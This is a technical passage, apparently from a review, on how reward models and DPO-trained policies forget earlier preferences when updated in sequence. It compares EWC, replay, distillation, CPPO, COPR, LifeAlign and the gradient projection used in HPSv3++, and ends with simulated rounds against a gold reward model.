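DPO puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on it directly. Suppose the reference model gives the wifi refusal a log-probability of −40 and the instructions −42, a gap of 2. If training widens the gap to 10 and $\beta = 0.3$, the margin is 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4, which corresponds to a 92% probability that the refusal is preferred.

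A DPO policy learns from the same comparisons as a reward model, with the same loss, and its margins on earlier comparisons can shrink in the same way. The evidence about reward models is still indirect, because a reward model computes its score from one internal state at the end of the response, while DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so the two may store a preference in different parameters.

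The zero point also differs, because accuracy in this study is the share of pairs on which the policy has widened the gap since the start of training. If later training narrows the wifi gap from 10 to 1, the margin becomes −0.3 and the pair counts as an error, although the policy still gives the refusal a higher probability than the instructions. The untrained model scores 50% by definition.

### Four datasets in both orders

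The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, through LoRA adapters that hold about 1% of that number. Each goal got one pass over at most 9,000 comparisons. The datasets pair different goals:

- HH-RLHF has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, with almost no prompts in common.
- HelpSteer2 rates responses on several qualities, from which the researchers built comparisons for verbosity and coherence.
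- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers harmlessness and helpfulness, but its harmlessness pairs often set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer.
- UltraFeedback supplied comparisons for instruction-following and honesty, two goals that tend to favour the same responses.

The table shows how training on the second goal affected the model's performance on the first. The fourth column gives the effect of the same second dataset on a model that had never trained on the first dataset.

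| First goal, then second | Margin on first goal | Change | Change without the first stage | Accuracy on first goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | −0.218 | −0.362 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | −0.503 | −0.508 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | −0.273 | −0.363 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | −0.205 | −0.005 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
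| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | +2.859 | +1.318 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | +0.608 | +0.761 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | +6.919 | +6.152 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | +7.783 | +7.471 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, the harmless margin fell by 23.6% after helpfulness training, and the helpful margin fell by 68.8% after harmlessness training. The fourth column suggests that the larger drop reflects a conflict between the two datasets rather than helpfulness being more fragile. Harmlessness training lowered the helpful margin by 0.503 when it came second and by 0.508 when it came first, before any helpfulness training.

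The order also made little difference to the final model, which had margins of 0.71 for harmlessness and 0.28 for helpfulness in one order, and 0.61 and 0.23 in the other. The study compares only sequential runs, one for each order, so it doesn't show how much of the loss could be avoided by training on both datasets together.

The change had the same sign with and without the first stage in all eight cases, and in five of them the sizes differed by a quarter or less. This suggests that a team could run a simple check before updating its real reward model, by training a fresh copy on the new batch alone and seeing which way the old margins move.

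On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmless margin after the first stage was fifteen times that on HH-RLHF, and it rose further during helpfulness training. The helpfulness data reinforced the harmlessness training, so this result does not show whether a large margin would survive training that conflicts with it. Even in a model with no harmlessness training, the helpfulness data raised the harmless margin by 1.3, perhaps because the preferred responses were mostly benign.

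In the reverse order, the average helpful margin nearly doubled while accuracy fell by 9.9 points, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. The average margin can therefore rise even when the model ranks fewer pairs correctly, and margins can shrink without a drop in accuracy.

Part of the gain on UltraFeedback may come from DPO itself. The researchers measured every margin against the original model, but they reset the reference model at the start of the second training stage, as is common in sequential DPO. After instruction-following training, the average honesty margin was 7.5. An explicit reward model would get almost no gradient from a pair with that margin, because the gradient scales with $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.0006 at 7.5. Resetting the reference returns the same pair to a margin of 0, where the factor is 0.5. An explicit reward model would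 therefore probably not have nearly doubled its old margins.

### Which pairs lost their margin

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* sorts the held-out pairs by their margin after the first stage and divides them into quarters to see which pairs changed. The margin here is the difference in average log-probability per token, without a reference model, so the numbers are much smaller. In the table, a negative number means the margin fell during the second stage.

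| First goal, then second | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
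| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

In six of the eight runs, the quarter of pairs that the model judged most confidently changed the most, though not always in the same direction. This quarter lost the most helpfulness on HH-RLHF and gained the most on UltraFeedback. Confident judgments can therefore still change a lot in later training, which matters for EWC because a Fisher penalty gives confident pairs the least weight. Even the run with the worst losses improved 39% of its pairs, so a team that checks only a few familiar examples could easily miss the losses.

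Some of the losses in the highest quarter could be a statistical artefact. A pair can reach the top quarter partly because of chance factors in the first stage of training, such as the order of the data, and further training of any kind will tend to remove their effects. Margins then fall in the top quarter and rise in the bottom quarter, as in the run from coherence to verbosity. Sorting the pairs by their margins in a separately trained model would remove this artefact.

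The two ways of measuring margins can also give conflicting results. When training on coherence followed training on verbosity, the base-relative margin on verbosity fell by 6.7%, but the per-token margin rose on 61% of pairs. Verbosity pairs often differ in length, and averaging over tokens treats length differently from summing over them. Reward models avoid this ambiguity because they give one score per response.

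### What near-orthogonal gradients imply

The researchers conclude that forgetting probably doesn't happen mainly because the new data push the parameters in the opposite direction from the old. At several points in the second stage, they compared the gradient of the new loss with the gradient of the old loss on a fixed batch of old comparisons. A cosine of −1 would mean direct opposition and +1 full agreement. Across the eight runs, the average cosine lay between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. The researchers suggest drift or loss of exposure to old data as the cause instead. They call the gradient evidence suggestive, partly because they measured only the adapter's gradients.

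For a small training step with learning rate $\eta$, the old loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}^{\top} g_{\text{new}},$$

so right angles would mean no damage to first order. Damage could still come from curvature, which this formula leaves out.

But the measured cosines do not establish that the first-order effect was small. In the UltraFeedback run that ended with instruction-following, the honesty margin more than doubled, and the average cosine was −0.001. The cosine was nearly the same for this strong mutual support as for the 69% loss on HH-RLHF, where it was −0.007.

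Noise is a likely reason the measured cosine is so close to zero. A gradient from a small batch reflects the peculiarities of its examples as well as the overall goal. If the part that reflects the goal makes up only a tenth of each gradient's length, a true cosine of −0.7 would appear as −0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.007. That is still much larger in magnitude than chance would usually produce, since two random directions among 84 million parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. Comparing gradients from two batches for the same goal would show how high the measured cosine can go.

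A second test seems to have compared the adapter's second-stage movement mostly with random numbers. The researchers found that this movement was almost at right angles to the adapter as it stood after the first stage, but random numbers would give that result whatever the training goals. In the usual LoRA set-up, half of an adapter's matrices start with random values. With the study's settings there are 224 such matrices, and their starting values alone would have a total length of about $\sqrt{224 \times 32/3} = 48.9$. The measured lengths were 48.8 to 49.4. Subtracting the starting values before the comparison would fix the problem.

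These doubts matter for remedies that remove only conflicting gradients. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), for example, changes an update only if it would raise the loss on stored old examples, in which case it removes the harmful part. At a cosine of −0.007, that part is 0.7% of the update's length. Removing it would cancel all the first-order damage to the stored batch while hardly changing the update, but it would not protect other old pairs whose gradients point in different directions or prevent damage from curvature. At a positive cosine, GEM leaves the update unchanged.

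Results for these methods are mixed. In a six-task test in *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GEM reduced average forgetting only from 13.4 to 11.9 points. In *COPR*, a version that needs less computation because it uses one averaged old gradient reduced forgetting from 0.043 to 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, as much as EWC did. Near-orthogonality is a reason to test these methods carefully, but not to rule them out. Keeping many old gradient directions instead of one average would cover more of the old pairs.

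### A reward model and a policy trained in sequence

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *CPPO*, because they trained both the policy and an explicit reward model on one dataset after another. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model learned first from about 52,000 comparisons between summaries of relationship posts, then from about 40,000 covering 28 other topics.

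In one version, they added a penalty called memory aware synapses (MAS) during the second stage. Like EWC, MAS anchors important parameters to their old values, but it rates importance by how strongly the model's output responds to each parameter. This requires no labels, and the rating does not fade merely because the model's predicted preferences approach certainty. The results form a small retention matrix for a real reward model:

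| Reward model | Relationship posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| After relationship posts | 74.4% | – |
| After other posts, no penalty | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After other posts, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |

Without a penalty, the model's accuracy on the first topic fell by 4.7 points, or about 2,100 of the 45,000 test comparisons. MAS halved that drop and lowered accuracy on the new topics by only 0.1 points. The test sets are too large for sampling error to explain the difference, but each figure seems to come from a single training run. The model also made five passes over each dataset, more than is usual for reward models. The comparison shows that an importance penalty can help a language reward model, but it covers only one update between similar tasks and does not include EWC.

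The same experiment offers rare evidence of how forgetting passes from the reward model to the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored its outputs with a larger reward model trained on all the comparisons. When the reward model used to train the policy had no penalty, the policy's score on relationship posts fell by 0.144 after the second stage. With the MAS-protected reward model, it fell by 0.080, so protecting the reward model alone prevented nearly half of the policy's forgetting. Retraining both models on all the data reduced the fall to 0.061.

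Their own method, continual PPO (CPPO), protects the policy. It penalises changes in the log-probability of each response, and gives each response one weight for learning and another for retention. The weights depend on the response's reward and on how likely the policy is to produce it:

- If both are high, CPPO raises both weights, to consolidate good behaviour.
- If only one is high, it raises the learning weight and lowers the retention weight, so that the policy can drop a likely bad response or pick up an unlikely good one.
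- If both are low, it lowers both weights, because the response is probably noise.

The score on relationship posts rose by 0.161 during the second stage when the retention weights were learned and varied by response, but fell by 0.051 when every response had the same weight.

CPPO protects the policy, but the reward model still needs its own protection, because CPPO's derivation assumes that the current reward model scores old responses about the same as the previous one did. If an update has reversed the preference for a refusal, CPPO will treat the refusal as a bad response and preserve it less strongly.

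In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues divided 18 Reddit forums into three groups, one for each training stage, chosen so that reward models trained on one group did poorly on another. Both models had seven billion parameters. Average forgetting was 0.016 with CPPO and 0.020 with ordinary PPO, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviations were about 0.03, so this test gives no clear evidence that CPPO retains more.

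### Fixed targets for old preferences

COPR, from an overlapping team, drops the separate reward model and trains only the policy in sequence. It responds to a weakness of DPO, whose Bradley-Terry loss can always fall further if the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, so replaying an old pair keeps pushing the two responses apart. *COPR* reports that DPO with replay greatly widened the gap on replayed pairs and made the policy's responses less varied.

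COPR gives each pair a fixed target instead. It takes the old policy's relative probabilities for the available responses, shifts them towards the human ranking by a limited amount, and trains the new policy to match. Suppose the old policy finds a refusal and a set of instructions equally likely. With $\beta = 1$ and bonuses of +0.5 and −0.5, the target for the refusal is

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}} = 73\%,$$

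and further training does not push it towards 100%.

In later rounds, COPR replays a sample of old prompts with their stored targets. At the start of each round, it measures how far the policy already is from the old targets, then applies a constraint meant to keep that distance from growing. If the distance does grow, a multiplier automatically strengthens the constraint. Average performance over the three tasks fell from 0.778 to 0.759 when the researchers fixed the multiplier at 1, and to 0.712 when they removed the constraint.

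This is a form of distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an older model's outputs. It would suit reward models well, because a team could store the old model's margin for each replayed pair as a single number and penalise the new model for departing from it. This would keep a margin of 5 near 5 without using the stored curvature that makes EWC unreliable for confident pairs. The multiplier could also help with EWC, where developers otherwise have to choose $\lambda$ in advance. Neither idea comes with a test on a separate reward model.

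In the main test in *COPR*, a seven-billion-parameter policy learned to answer questions, then to summarise posts, then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. COPR scored 0.778 on average and CPPO 0.742. The researchers attribute CPPO's lower score to its sequentially trained reward model, which they call "a significant bottleneck" when the tasks differ in kind. On the 18 Reddit forums, where the task stays the same, CPPO scored higher, with 0.890 to COPR's 0.877. The reward model explanation is plausible, but policy scores alone cannot confirm it.

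An earlier version of COPR needed few old examples. In *COPR*, its average performance was 0.764 with 1% of the old data and 0.784 with 10%, while forgetting fell from 0.041 to 0.019. Forgetting varied just as much with task order, from 0.027 to 0.049 across four orders.

The first version also had its own small reward model, a scoring layer on top of the policy. *COPR* used this layer instead of people to label comparisons from later groups of forums. The average score was 0.897 with human labels throughout, 0.902 with one group labelled by the layer, and 0.887 with two. The layer evidently carried over to new topics, but these scores measure the policy, so they do not show how many old comparisons the layer still ordered correctly.

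### Six tasks and a filter on updates

Li and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with six datasets in turn, the longest sequence of the four studies. The datasets covered instructions, answers to general questions, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. They also used DPO, so they updated only the policy. Their method, LifeAlign, combines replay with two further steps.

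The first step changes the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\sigma(m))^2 \log \sigma(m),$$

so that training concentrates on pairs the model finds difficult. The factor in front is the weight that the empirical Fisher gives to a correctly ordered pair, so it is close to zero for confident pairs. But EWC stores the low weight permanently, whereas this loss recomputes it at every step. If new data drag a replayed pair from a margin of 5 down to 0, its weight rises to 0.25 and the loss starts to defend it. The defence comes late, after most of the margin has gone, but it does come.

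The second step filters the adapter's update after each task:

1. It breaks the update into separate directions and keeps the strongest ones, enough to account for 90% of its squared size.
2. It splits the result into a part that lies along earlier tasks' updates and a part at right angles to all of them.
3. It halves the first part, keeps the second in full, and adds both to the model.

The filter weakens updates that overlap with earlier ones, even when they would have reinforced an old preference. Such cases occur with UltraFeedback.

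An AI judge scored the policy's responses out of 100. Without the new loss or the filter, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 7.0 points by the end of the sequence. The loss alone reduced the fall to 4.5 points and the filter alone to 0.01, so most of the benefit came from the filter. Using both raised scores by 1.3 points. When Li and colleagues varied the filter's two settings separately, performance peaked when it kept half of the overlapping part and 90% of the update's squared size. Leaving the overlap untouched or skipping the trimming gave worse results, so both parts of the filter seem to help. The updates for different goals probably overlapped to some degree, since the filter would have had little overlap to remove if they were almost at right angles.

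### How EWC, distillation and replay compared

All three studies include older methods as baselines. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in performance on earlier tasks, so a negative number means performance improved. Each study has its own scale, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Measure | No protection | EWC | Distillation | Replay | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
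| Zhang and colleagues, 2 stages | Forgetting | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.030 | – | −0.161 |
| | Final score | 2.61 | 2.80 | 2.82 | – | 3.21 |
| *COPR*, 3 stages | Forgetting | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| | Final score | 0.720 | 0.736 | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| Li and colleagues, 6 stages | Forgetting | 13.4 | 8.8 | – | 4.5 | −0.9 |
| | Final score | 22.3 | 26.1 | – | 32.2 | 37.7 |

EWC reduced forgetting by roughly 35% to 70% in all three studies, and the final score also rose, but each study used it to protect the policy rather than the reward model. The distillation baseline, learning without forgetting, did about as well. It records the old model's outputs on the new examples before training starts and penalises changes to them, so it needs no old data or Fisher values. A reward model version would keep the old margins on new response pairs. But if the new batch contains only cooking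 and code, keeping those margins would protect safety judgments about poisons or wifi passwords only by chance.

The results for replay are harder to compare because the replay baseline in *COPR* used DPO, while the versions with EWC and distillation used supervised training on the preferred responses alone. DPO reached higher scores at first, so its scores had further to fall. This may be why it forgot more but still ended with higher scores. The same applies to the COPR method, which forgot more than EWC in this version but ended with the best average.

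The comparison by Li and colleagues is more even, since every baseline went through both supervised training and DPO. In it, replay led to half as much forgetting as EWC. But two of their three measures count words and phrases shared with a reference answer, so a mere change of style can count as forgetting. By the AI judge's scores, replay led to more forgetting than LifeAlign, by 8.0 points with Qwen, 4.7 with Llama and 1.8 with Mistral.

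With at most six stages, these sequences are also too short to test for drift from a moving anchor and growing stiffness, two known weaknesses of EWC that build up over many rounds. Adapters add another uncertainty because they limit how the model can change. Training every parameter would give an update more ways to leave old judgments intact, but also more ways to damage them.

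## Updating an image reward model without losing the old one

Image generators improve quickly, so the reward models that score their output need updating. *HPSv3++*, from June 2026, is a rare published case in which developers updated an explicit reward model for a newer generator and tried to preserve the reward model's old judgments. The reward model learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, as language reward models do.

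### Why the old model failed on newer images

The old model, HPSv3, was already a response to the same problem. Its predecessor ordered 83.3% of pairs correctly on a test set from its own time, but only 65.3% on one that included newer generators. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used full retraining, starting from a general image and text model and making two passes over 1.5 million old and new comparisons on 48 GPUs. HPSv3 reached 85.4% on the older test and 76.9% on the newer one.

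The newest generators in HPSv3's training data dated from 2024. *HPSv3++* reports that on newer images HPSv3 gave some off-topic or poor pictures high scores and underrated some good ones. The type of comparison also mattered, because much of the training data paired images from different generators, where one image is often plainly better. In reinforcement learning, a reward model has to rank several images by the same generator, which become more alike as training goes on. In one such run, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

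Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, found the same two difficulties in other models. AI judges agreed with people up to 12% more often when the two responses came from different models than when they came from the same one. ImageReward, an older reward model, correctly ranked only 54.0% of image pairs from recent generators. But the benchmark leaves out pairs that a panel of AI judges found easy, so its age does not explain all of ImageReward's low score.

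For the update, *HPSv3++* used Qwen-Image, a generator whose images HPSv3 had not been trained on, to make six images for each of 185,000 prompts. Annotators chose the best and worst image in each group, once for prompt following and once for aesthetic quality. After cleaning, about 212,000 pairs remained. HPSv3 ordered 74.5% of the held-out aesthetic pairs and 73.3% of the held-out prompt-following pairs correctly, not far below the 76.9% on its own test set.

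Those figures probably overstate HPSv3's performance, because the team used it to clean the labels. They discarded a pair if HPSv3 and a second AI judge both disagreed with the annotator. This removes annotation errors, but it also removes some of HPSv3's mistakes from the test set, and some of the disagreements between old and new judgments that could cause forgetting.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

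The first training stage makes one pass over 191,466 new pairs, with 285,000 old pairs as a reference. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ of the loss on a batch of new pairs.
2. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ of the loss on a batch of old pairs, at the current parameters.
3. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, update the model with $g_{\text{new}}$ unchanged. A small step that lowers the new loss will then lower the loss on the old batch too.
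4. Otherwise, remove the part of $g_{\text{new}}$ that lies along $g_{\text{ref}}$ and update the model with what remains:

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - c\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $c$ is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of $g_{\text{ref}}$.

Take a model with two parameters, where $g_{\text{new}} = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (-1, 2)$. The inner product is −3 − 2 = −5, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of $g_{\text{ref}}$ is 5, so $c = -5/5$, and the projection gives

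$$g_{\text{proj}} = (3,-1) - \frac{-5}{5}\,(-1,2) = (2,1).$$

This is at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$, since their dot product is −2 + 2 = 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, the original step would lower the new loss by about 0.10 and raise the old loss by 0.05. The projected step would lower the new loss by 0.05 and leave the old loss unchanged, to first order.

The projection therefore halves the progress on the new pairs. In general, it keeps a fraction $1-\cos^2\theta$ of that progress, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients, and here $\cos\theta = -0.71$. If the cosines were as close to zero as those measured in sequential DPO training, the projection would barely change the updates. *HPSv3++* does not report how often or how strongly the gradients conflicted.

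The protection also depends on which old pairs are in the reference batch. Each GPU used only two at a time, or 16 across eight GPUs. A rare kind of judgment will be missing from most batches of that size, and in those steps the method protects it only if its gradient resembles those of the sampled pairs.

### Measuring the old loss at every step

EWC measures curvature once and uses that measurement for the rest of the update. Gradient projection recomputes the gradient of the old loss at every step, so the information stays current as the parameters change. As with the loss in LifeAlign, a pair the model ranks confidently has little influence at first but gains more if training shrinks its margin.

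Projection only removes the harmful parts of new updates, so it does not restore a margin that has already shrunk. If a margin shrinks because of curvature, or because a step's reference batch missed the relevant pairs, it stays smaller unless later updates happen to restore it. An EWC penalty, by contrast, pulls parameters towards their old values.

The main drawback is that the developer must keep the old comparisons. The team also needed old data because they replaced the underlying network, Qwen2-VL-7B, with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. EWC's anchor and Fisher values describe individual parameters of the old network, which have no counterparts in the new one. The team began the update from a version of HPSv3 that they had already adapted to the new network. A developer with only a stored penalty would have needed another way to transfer the old preferences, such as training the new network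 to reproduce the old model's scores.

#### A borrowed name

*HPSv3++* calls its method orthogonal gradient descent, but the original method of that name works differently. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, stored many gradients at the end of each task and then deleted the data. During later training, they removed from each new gradient every component along a stored direction, even if it would have helped the old task. They stored gradients of the network's outputs rather than its loss, so that examples the network predicted confidently would still count. In a reward model, the equivalent would be the gradient of the margin on each old pair.

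*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that the memory needed to store gradients grows with the number of gradients times the number of parameters. For an eight-billion-parameter model, one gradient needs 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the 200 that Farajtabar and colleagues stored in their digit experiments would need 3.2 terabytes. Stored gradients also become outdated. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the original method resists forgetting, but their proof assumes an idealised regime where these gradients stay fixed during training.

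*HPSv3++* uses the formula that Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* as a more efficient form of Gradient Episodic Memory. The formula replaces a separate constraint for every old task with one constraint on the average old loss. That makes each step much faster, but the average can conceal a decline on one kind of old judgment when another improves.

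The projection method that uses fewer resources, the reference batch, is not necessarily worse at retaining old tasks. Farajtabar and colleagues compared it with stored gradients on five scrambled-digit tasks, storing 200 examples for the reference batch method and 200 gradients for the other. Final accuracy on the first task was 85.5% with a reference batch, 79.5% with stored gradients, 64.5% with EWC and 60.6% with ordinary training. The two projection methods were about equal on the other four tasks.

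### Accuracy before and after the update

The ablations in *HPSv3++* separate the effect of the new network from that of the two training stages. The table shows accuracy on HPSv3's test set and the two new ones.

| Reward model | Old test | New: aesthetics | New: prompt-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original network | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3, new network | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
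| After stage 1 | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After stage 2 | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Changing the network raised accuracy on the old test by 0.7 points but lowered it by about 6 to 7 points on the new tests. Part of that drop may come from the label cleaning, which removed some of the original HPSv3's errors but not its successor's.

Relative to the same network, training on the new comparisons in stage 1 raised accuracy by 7.5 points on aesthetics and 12.4 on prompt-following, and lowered it by only 1.1 points on the old test. Compared with the original HPSv3, however, stage 1 barely improved aesthetic judgments (74.7% against 74.5%).

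The headline 9.8-point gain on the old test comes entirely from stage 2, which does not use gradient projection. In this stage the team froze most of the network and trained a few smaller parts, including a module that estimates a generator's capability from its images. They used the new aesthetic pairs and unlabelled images from several generators, and trained the model to rank images from different generators. The old test also compares generators, so much of the gain may come from learning to recognise the stronger one. The model now scores well above HPSv3's original accuracy, which better retention of old judgments cannot explain.

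The finished model did slightly worse than HPSv3 on two still older tests. Accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.0% on ImageReward's test set and by about two points, to 70.5%, on PickScore's. HPSv3 had trained on 470,000 comparisons from these two sources, but the reference data for stage 1 came from HPSv3's main dataset. The small losses are consistent with the method protecting only the preferences its reference data cover, although stage 2 or the change of network could also have caused them.

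The update produced a better training signal for generators. The team trained Qwen-Image once with each reward model, and 12 annotators compared the results on 100 prompts. They preferred the images from the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The comparison used the finished model, so it does not isolate the effect of projection.

### The missing comparison

*HPSv3++* does not compare projection with plain fine-tuning on the new pairs, or with training on a mixture of old and new ones. The 1.1-point loss in stage 1 might have been just as small without projection, because the team used a very low learning rate and a single pass, which limit forgetting on their own. The experiment therefore shows that an image reward model can learn from a new generator with little loss of old accuracy, but not that projection kept the loss small.

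The comparison between projection and replay, which mixes stored pairs into the new training data, matters most because both methods use the same stored pairs and need about the same computation. Projection uses the old pairs only to check each update, while replay trains on them at every step and can keep strengthening old judgments. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, compared replay with A-GEM, a projection method, on a long sequence of small image classification tasks, with one pass over each. Replay beat A-GEM by 1.7 points with one stored image per class and by more than 5 points with 13. They found that A-GEM underfitted because it never trained on the stored examples.

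A more recent study of image reward models also favours adding data, though to address a different kind of loss. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could tell which of two captions matched an image. HPSv3 averaged 76.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model they name as its starting point, averaged 89.4%. Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL instead, so the gap may not measure exactly what HPSv3 lost in training. The weakness also affected a generator trained with HPSv3, which produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when asked for a flat vector logo on a white one.

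Su and colleagues then trained a smaller reward model and tried several cautious forms of fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters and training only the last four layers preserved slightly more visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy, and averaging the weights with those of the original model did not help. Adding pairs that show one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, as 24% of the training data, did work. The model then reached 66.3% on ImageReward's test set, about the same as HPSv3, with much better visual understanding. They did not test gradient projection or EWC, and the visual understanding they tried to preserve came from general pretraining, not from earlier preference data.

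Stage 1 of *HPSv3++* took only about two hours on eight GPUs. Running it twice more from the same starting point, once without projection and once with mixed data, would do much to settle the question.

### Score spread as a sign of familiarity

*HPSv3++* also looked for a sign of familiarity that needs no human labels. For each prompt, it scored a group of images from one generator and computed the standard deviation of the scores. The table gives averages over 500 groups for each generator.

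| Generator | HPSv3 | After stage 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, new to HPSv3 | 2.79 | 5.63 | +102% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator | 3.53 | 3.65 | +3.4% |

The spread of scores doubled on the new generator's images and hardly changed on the old one's. The Bradley-Terry loss could explain this, because it keeps falling as the preferred image's score rises further above the other's, so training pushes apart the scores of images like those in the training data. A reward model that hasn't learned which differences matter in a new generator's images will tend to give them similar scores. The result is therefore consistent with the model having learned the new images without losing its sensitivity to the old ones.

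But spread measures only how far apart the scores are. Reversing the ranking of the images in a group leaves the spread unchanged, so a model with a stable spread on old images could still have lost its old judgments. Doubling every score doubles the spread without changing any rankings. The baseline in this comparison is the original HPSv3, so the change of network may also have affected the scale.

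A wide spread of scores can also reflect overconfidence. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.63, two images' scores differ by 6.4 on average, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a preference probability of 99.8%. Yet after stage 1 the model ordered only 75% to 80% of the new test pairs correctly.

The team tested whether the spread of scores affects accuracy by training the stage 1 model on unlabelled images to either widen or narrow the spread. Widening it did not improve accuracy on the old test, which stayed at about 77.5% over 3,000 steps. Narrowing it reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

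Stage 2 makes spread harder to interpret because its loss directly rewards wider spreads. It also gives the model the generator's current reinforcement learning step as an input and trains it to spread scores more at later steps. Changing only this input raised the spread from 0.72 to 1.05 for the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. The finished model's spread grew from 1.23 to 2.67 over a reinforcement learning run in which HPSv3's shrank, but some of that growth would have occurred even with unchanged images.

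## Four simulated rounds against a known true reward

*HPSv3++* describes a single update and does not test the alternatives alongside it. In a simulation, the update loop is easy to repeat and vary. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model's scores define the true reward in this experiment, so the researchers could measure how far each smaller reward model departed from it.

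### The set-up

The gold model has seven billion parameters and comes from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. The policy has 410 million parameters. The proxy reward models that train it have 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. In each round, the policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. A new proxy then made five passes over its training data, and the policy trained against it with PPO for 6,000 steps.

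Every 300 steps, the proxy and the gold model both scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. Wolf and colleagues plotted these scores against KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy's outputs from where they started. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except the simplest baseline, which had four.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive regardless of which comparisons the proxy had trained on. The gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained.

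*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an earlier study that also used a gold model, predicted something like this. Its formula implies that repeated rounds should reduce the errors a proxy makes on responses unlike any in its training data, because new comparisons cover those responses. Repeated rounds should not remove the error that comes from picking the highest score, which favours responses whose scores happen to be too high. The remaining overoptimisation fits the prediction, although Wolf and colleagues did not measure the two sources of error separately.

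### Which comparisons to keep

By the fourth round, a proxy could train on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all 4,000, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from the four rounds. Training on all 4,000 worked best. The advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats, and the same ranking had already appeared in the second round. The sample did slightly better than the latest data alone, and including each instruction exactly once in the sample helped a little more.

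The proxy trained on all the data had four times as many comparisons as the others, so its lead does not show that old comparisons are valuable because they are old. A fairer test is to compare the proxies trained on the sample and on the latest data, which each had 1,000 comparisons. The difference between them was small, so most of the benefit probably came from having more data. Wolf and colleagues did not train a proxy on 4,000 fresh comparisons from the latest policy, which would have settled the question.

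Old comparisons also contained little information that the new ones lacked. The gold model never changed and the instructions came from one pool, so every batch reflected the same preferences and only the responses differed. Dropping an earlier batch would do much more harm if the topics changed between rounds.

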